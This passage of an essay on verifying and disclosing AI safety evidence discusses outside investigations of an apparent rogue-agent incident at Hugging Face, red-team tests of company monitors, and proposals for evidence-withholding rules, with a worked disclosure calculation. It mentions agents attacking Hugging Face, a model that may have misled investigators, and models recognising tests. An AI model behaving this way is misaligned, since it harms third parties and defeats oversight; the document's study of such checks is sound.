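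The public therefore learned a lot from three outsiders with confidential access. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* says their assessment also informed the company's analysis. OpenAI was still investigating at the time and might have reached the same conclusions alone, but readers would have had less reason to believe its findings.

#### What the investigators could not examine

OpenAI and the investigators agreed on seven questions about the agents. The questions did not cover the subjects most likely to embarrass the company: how well its safeguards had worked, how far the security breach had gone, and whether its own investigation and planned remedies were adequate. The investigators also could not query the main model involved, which OpenAI had deactivated and encrypted. When both reports came out, Forlini (2026) pointed out in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports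 on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* that OpenAI had still not disclosed some information.

OpenAI could redact any private information except the general scope and terms of the work. The investigators' private report quoted more than 100 passages of the agents' reasoning. OpenAI limited the public version to 30, citing intellectual property, so the investigators paraphrased some of the others. They stated on the first page that, except where noted, OpenAI had removed nothing important to their conclusions. A statement like this takes little effort to include and is very useful, because readers otherwise have to guess whether a redaction matters.

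METR took no payment from OpenAI but accepted about $400,000 worth of free use of its models for the analysis. Its need for future access was probably a stronger influence. The investigators wrote that they knew their work might discourage companies from inviting outsiders in after a serious incident, and that this affected some of their drafting and redaction decisions, though they stood by their substantive conclusions. Their candour counts in their favour, but what they disclosed also shows how an independent evaluator can become a friendly reviewer without any threat from the company.

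Access to the data was not enough, because three investigators could not read it all in six days. They relied heavily on AI agents to analyse the transcripts and found that the agents made errors. The agents ran on a model that had taken part in the incident, and the investigators could not rule out that it had misled them. A company could in theory overwhelm an evaluator by handing over everything, so an agreement about access should also allow enough time and staff to use the data.

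#### Evaluators inside companies

Investigators who arrive after an accident need an invitation. *We Must Pace the Frontier*, a September 2026 essay by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for outside evaluators to work inside AI companies. Anthropic committed to this, and Altman pledged that OpenAI would do the same, according to the news agency ANI. An evaluator already in the building may notice a problem that the company has not reported, but may also become reluctant to criticise people they see every day.

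Two short trials suggest that such access can reveal faults. In March 2026 METR reported that one of its staff had spent three weeks attacking some of the systems Anthropic uses to monitor its AI agents, and had found several new vulnerabilities. In October it reported a similar exercise at OpenAI, where a METR employee and a Redwood employee also found new vulnerabilities in three weeks. These evaluators could test the systems directly, whereas someone reviewing a report must rely largely on the company's description.

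The September pledges are only promises, and companies have weakened earlier ones (see section 4). Their value will depend a lot on whether a company can end the arrangement without explanation and whether the evaluators may say publicly that the company refused a request.

### Rules for withholding evidence

In these examples, the company largely controlled what outsiders saw. Two proposals from 2026 would instead make authors follow the same rules when they withhold evidence.

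*NeurIPS Should Require Reproducibility Standards for Frontier AI Safety Claims* (Vishwarupe, Flechais and colleagues, May 2026) proposes rules for papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. The rules would cover papers which argue that an advanced AI model is safe enough, is below some danger threshold or has adequate protections. Submitting authors would list every such claim and assign it to one of three tiers.

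| Tier | Who can examine the evidence | What the authors may conclude |
|---|---|---|
| Public | Anyone, with enough material to repeat the test | Whatever the evidence supports |
| Controlled | A confidential panel or approved auditors, while the public gets a summary and the reasons for any redactions | A strong but qualified claim |
| Restricted | Nobody outside | Background only, and never that a model is safe enough to release |

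The third tier is the best idea in the proposal. A company could keep its evidence completely secret, but it would have to give up the conclusion it wanted to draw from that evidence. The rule would apply whether the reason for secrecy was a hazard, a commercial advantage or embarrassment, so nobody would have to determine the motive.

For the second tier, a panel of five to seven people would examine the evidence on secure computers and keep no copies. The panel would review at most five papers in each round of the trial, which Vishwarupe and colleagues estimate would need 200 to 300 hours in total. Members would step aside if they had written a paper with the authors in the previous five years. The panel would publish a short statement on each paper. In an invented example, it accepts a claim based on 2,400 secret test questions but warns that nobody checked whether the model had recognised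 the test.

Independent panel members would be hard to find, because few people are qualified and many of them have worked with the companies. The proposal's main text allows only unaffiliated academics and staff of government AI institutes, but an appendix also admits people from organisations such as METR, as long as no single developer provides most of the organisation's money. Companies could also avoid the rules by publishing on their own websites. Vishwarupe and colleagues reply that companies want the prestige of peer review. That may be true of their research papers, but companies already publish system cards without peer review.

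#### A public log

In July 2026, Navaie proposed in *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* that a committee decide whether a result is too dangerous to publish. The committee would include at least the study's leader, a safety reviewer with no connection to the study and an outside expert. It would have to record who could misuse the material and how, how likely and serious the harm would be, and whether redaction or controlled access would be enough. It would also have to choose a level of disclosure and set a date or condition for reconsidering it. Omitting any of this would be a reason to refuse the restriction.

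A public log would then record that the restriction existed, what kinds of material it covered, when the committee would reconsider it and who had signed it. Anyone could challenge the restriction, including on the grounds that the review date had passed. A second committee would hear the challenge, and at least half its members would be new to the case.

The log would help outsiders tell whether an organization has secret results, which the Singularity Institute's critics could not do. A false entry would require several named people to lie. But the committee is not fully independent, since the leader of the study sits on it. For less consequential research, a company could also replace the outside expert with its own safety team if the necessary knowledge was proprietary.

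Conjecture's policy suggests a stronger objection. Conjecture thought it dangerous even to reveal its interest in a published technique for training AI systems faster, because this might draw attention to the technique. Logging that a laboratory has withheld a training method could have the same effect. The committee could describe the material more vaguely, but outsiders would then learn less from the log. For most safety results, a broad category such as "test questions" should reveal little that is useful to anyone.

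Navaie also checked ten papers on AI alignment for signs of independent verification. None cited a replication by another team, an outside audit or an outside attempt to break its main result. Navaie classified the papers alone, and the sample is so small that the true share of alignment papers with such checks could be as high as 28 per cent. Even then, most papers would lack the kind of checking both proposals ask for.

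### A worked decision

A project still has to choose among these options for each result. Suppose a result has a 30 per cent chance of containing a flaw that would do 100 units of harm if nobody caught it. The project can keep the result to itself, show it to chosen reviewers or publish it. If somebody misuses the result, the harm is H.

| | Silence | Chosen reviewers | Publication |
|---|---|---|---|
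| Chance of catching the flaw | 20% | 60% | 80% |
| Expected loss from an uncaught flaw | 24 | 12 | 6 |
| Effort | 0 | 3 | 10 |
| Gains to others and in trust | 0 | 2 | 10 |
| Chance of misuse | 0 | 1% | 5% |
| Total expected loss | 24 | 13 + 0.01H | 6 + 0.05H |

For chosen reviewers, for example, the loss from an uncaught flaw is 0.3 × 0.4 × 100 = 12. Adding 3 for effort and subtracting 2 for the gains leaves 13, and the chance of misuse adds 0.01H. The project should pick the option with the smallest total, which depends on H. Two options are equally good when their totals are equal:

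Publication and chosen reviewers: 6 + 0.05H = 13 + 0.01H, so H = 175

Chosen reviewers and silence: 13 + 0.01H = 24, so H = 1,100

Publication is best if misuse would do less than 175 units of harm, slightly less than twice the harm the flaw would do. Between 175 and 1,100 units, the project should share the work only with chosen reviewers, and above 1,100 it should not share it at all. These thresholds shift substantially if one assumption changes.

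| Assumption that changes | Publish if H is | Use chosen reviewers if H is | Stay silent if H is |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Below 175 | 175 to 1,100 | Above 1,100 |
| The chance of a flaw is 10%, not 30% | Below 75 | 75 to 300 | Above 300 |
| Chosen reviewers catch 30% of flaws, not 60% | Below 360 | Never | Above 360 |
| Showing reviewers the result brings a 3% chance of misuse, not 1% | Below 350 | 350 to 367 | Above 367 |
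| Publication catches 60% of flaws, not 80% | Below 25 | 25 to 1,100 | Above 1,100 |
| The project ignores trust and gains to others | Never | Below 900 | Above 900 |

The middle option depends heavily on the quality of the reviewers. If they catch less than about 35 per cent of flaws, with the other figures unchanged, the project should either publish or stay silent. Friendly reviewers may well catch fewer than that. A group that leaks is almost as bad, because a 3 per cent chance of misuse leaves only a very narrow range in which reviewers are worthwhile.

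If Karnofsky was right that strangers rarely contribute anything new, publication may catch no more flaws than reviewers the project chooses. In that case, publishing is the best choice only for nearly harmless results, and a project that counts only its own benefits would never publish, even though its readers might gain a great deal.

H is the hardest number to estimate, and a project should use its average value, not its most likely one. Suppose the members think that misuse would probably do 100 units of harm, but see a one in twenty chance that it would do 40,000:

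0.95 × 100 + 0.05 × 40,000 = 2,095

The project would publish if it relied on the most likely figure but not if it relied on the average, so a small disagreement about the worst case can matter more than everything else in the table. Chosen reviewers can help too, because they may know better than the project how someone could misuse the result. If they persuade the project that the worst case is impossible, H falls to 100 and the project can publish.
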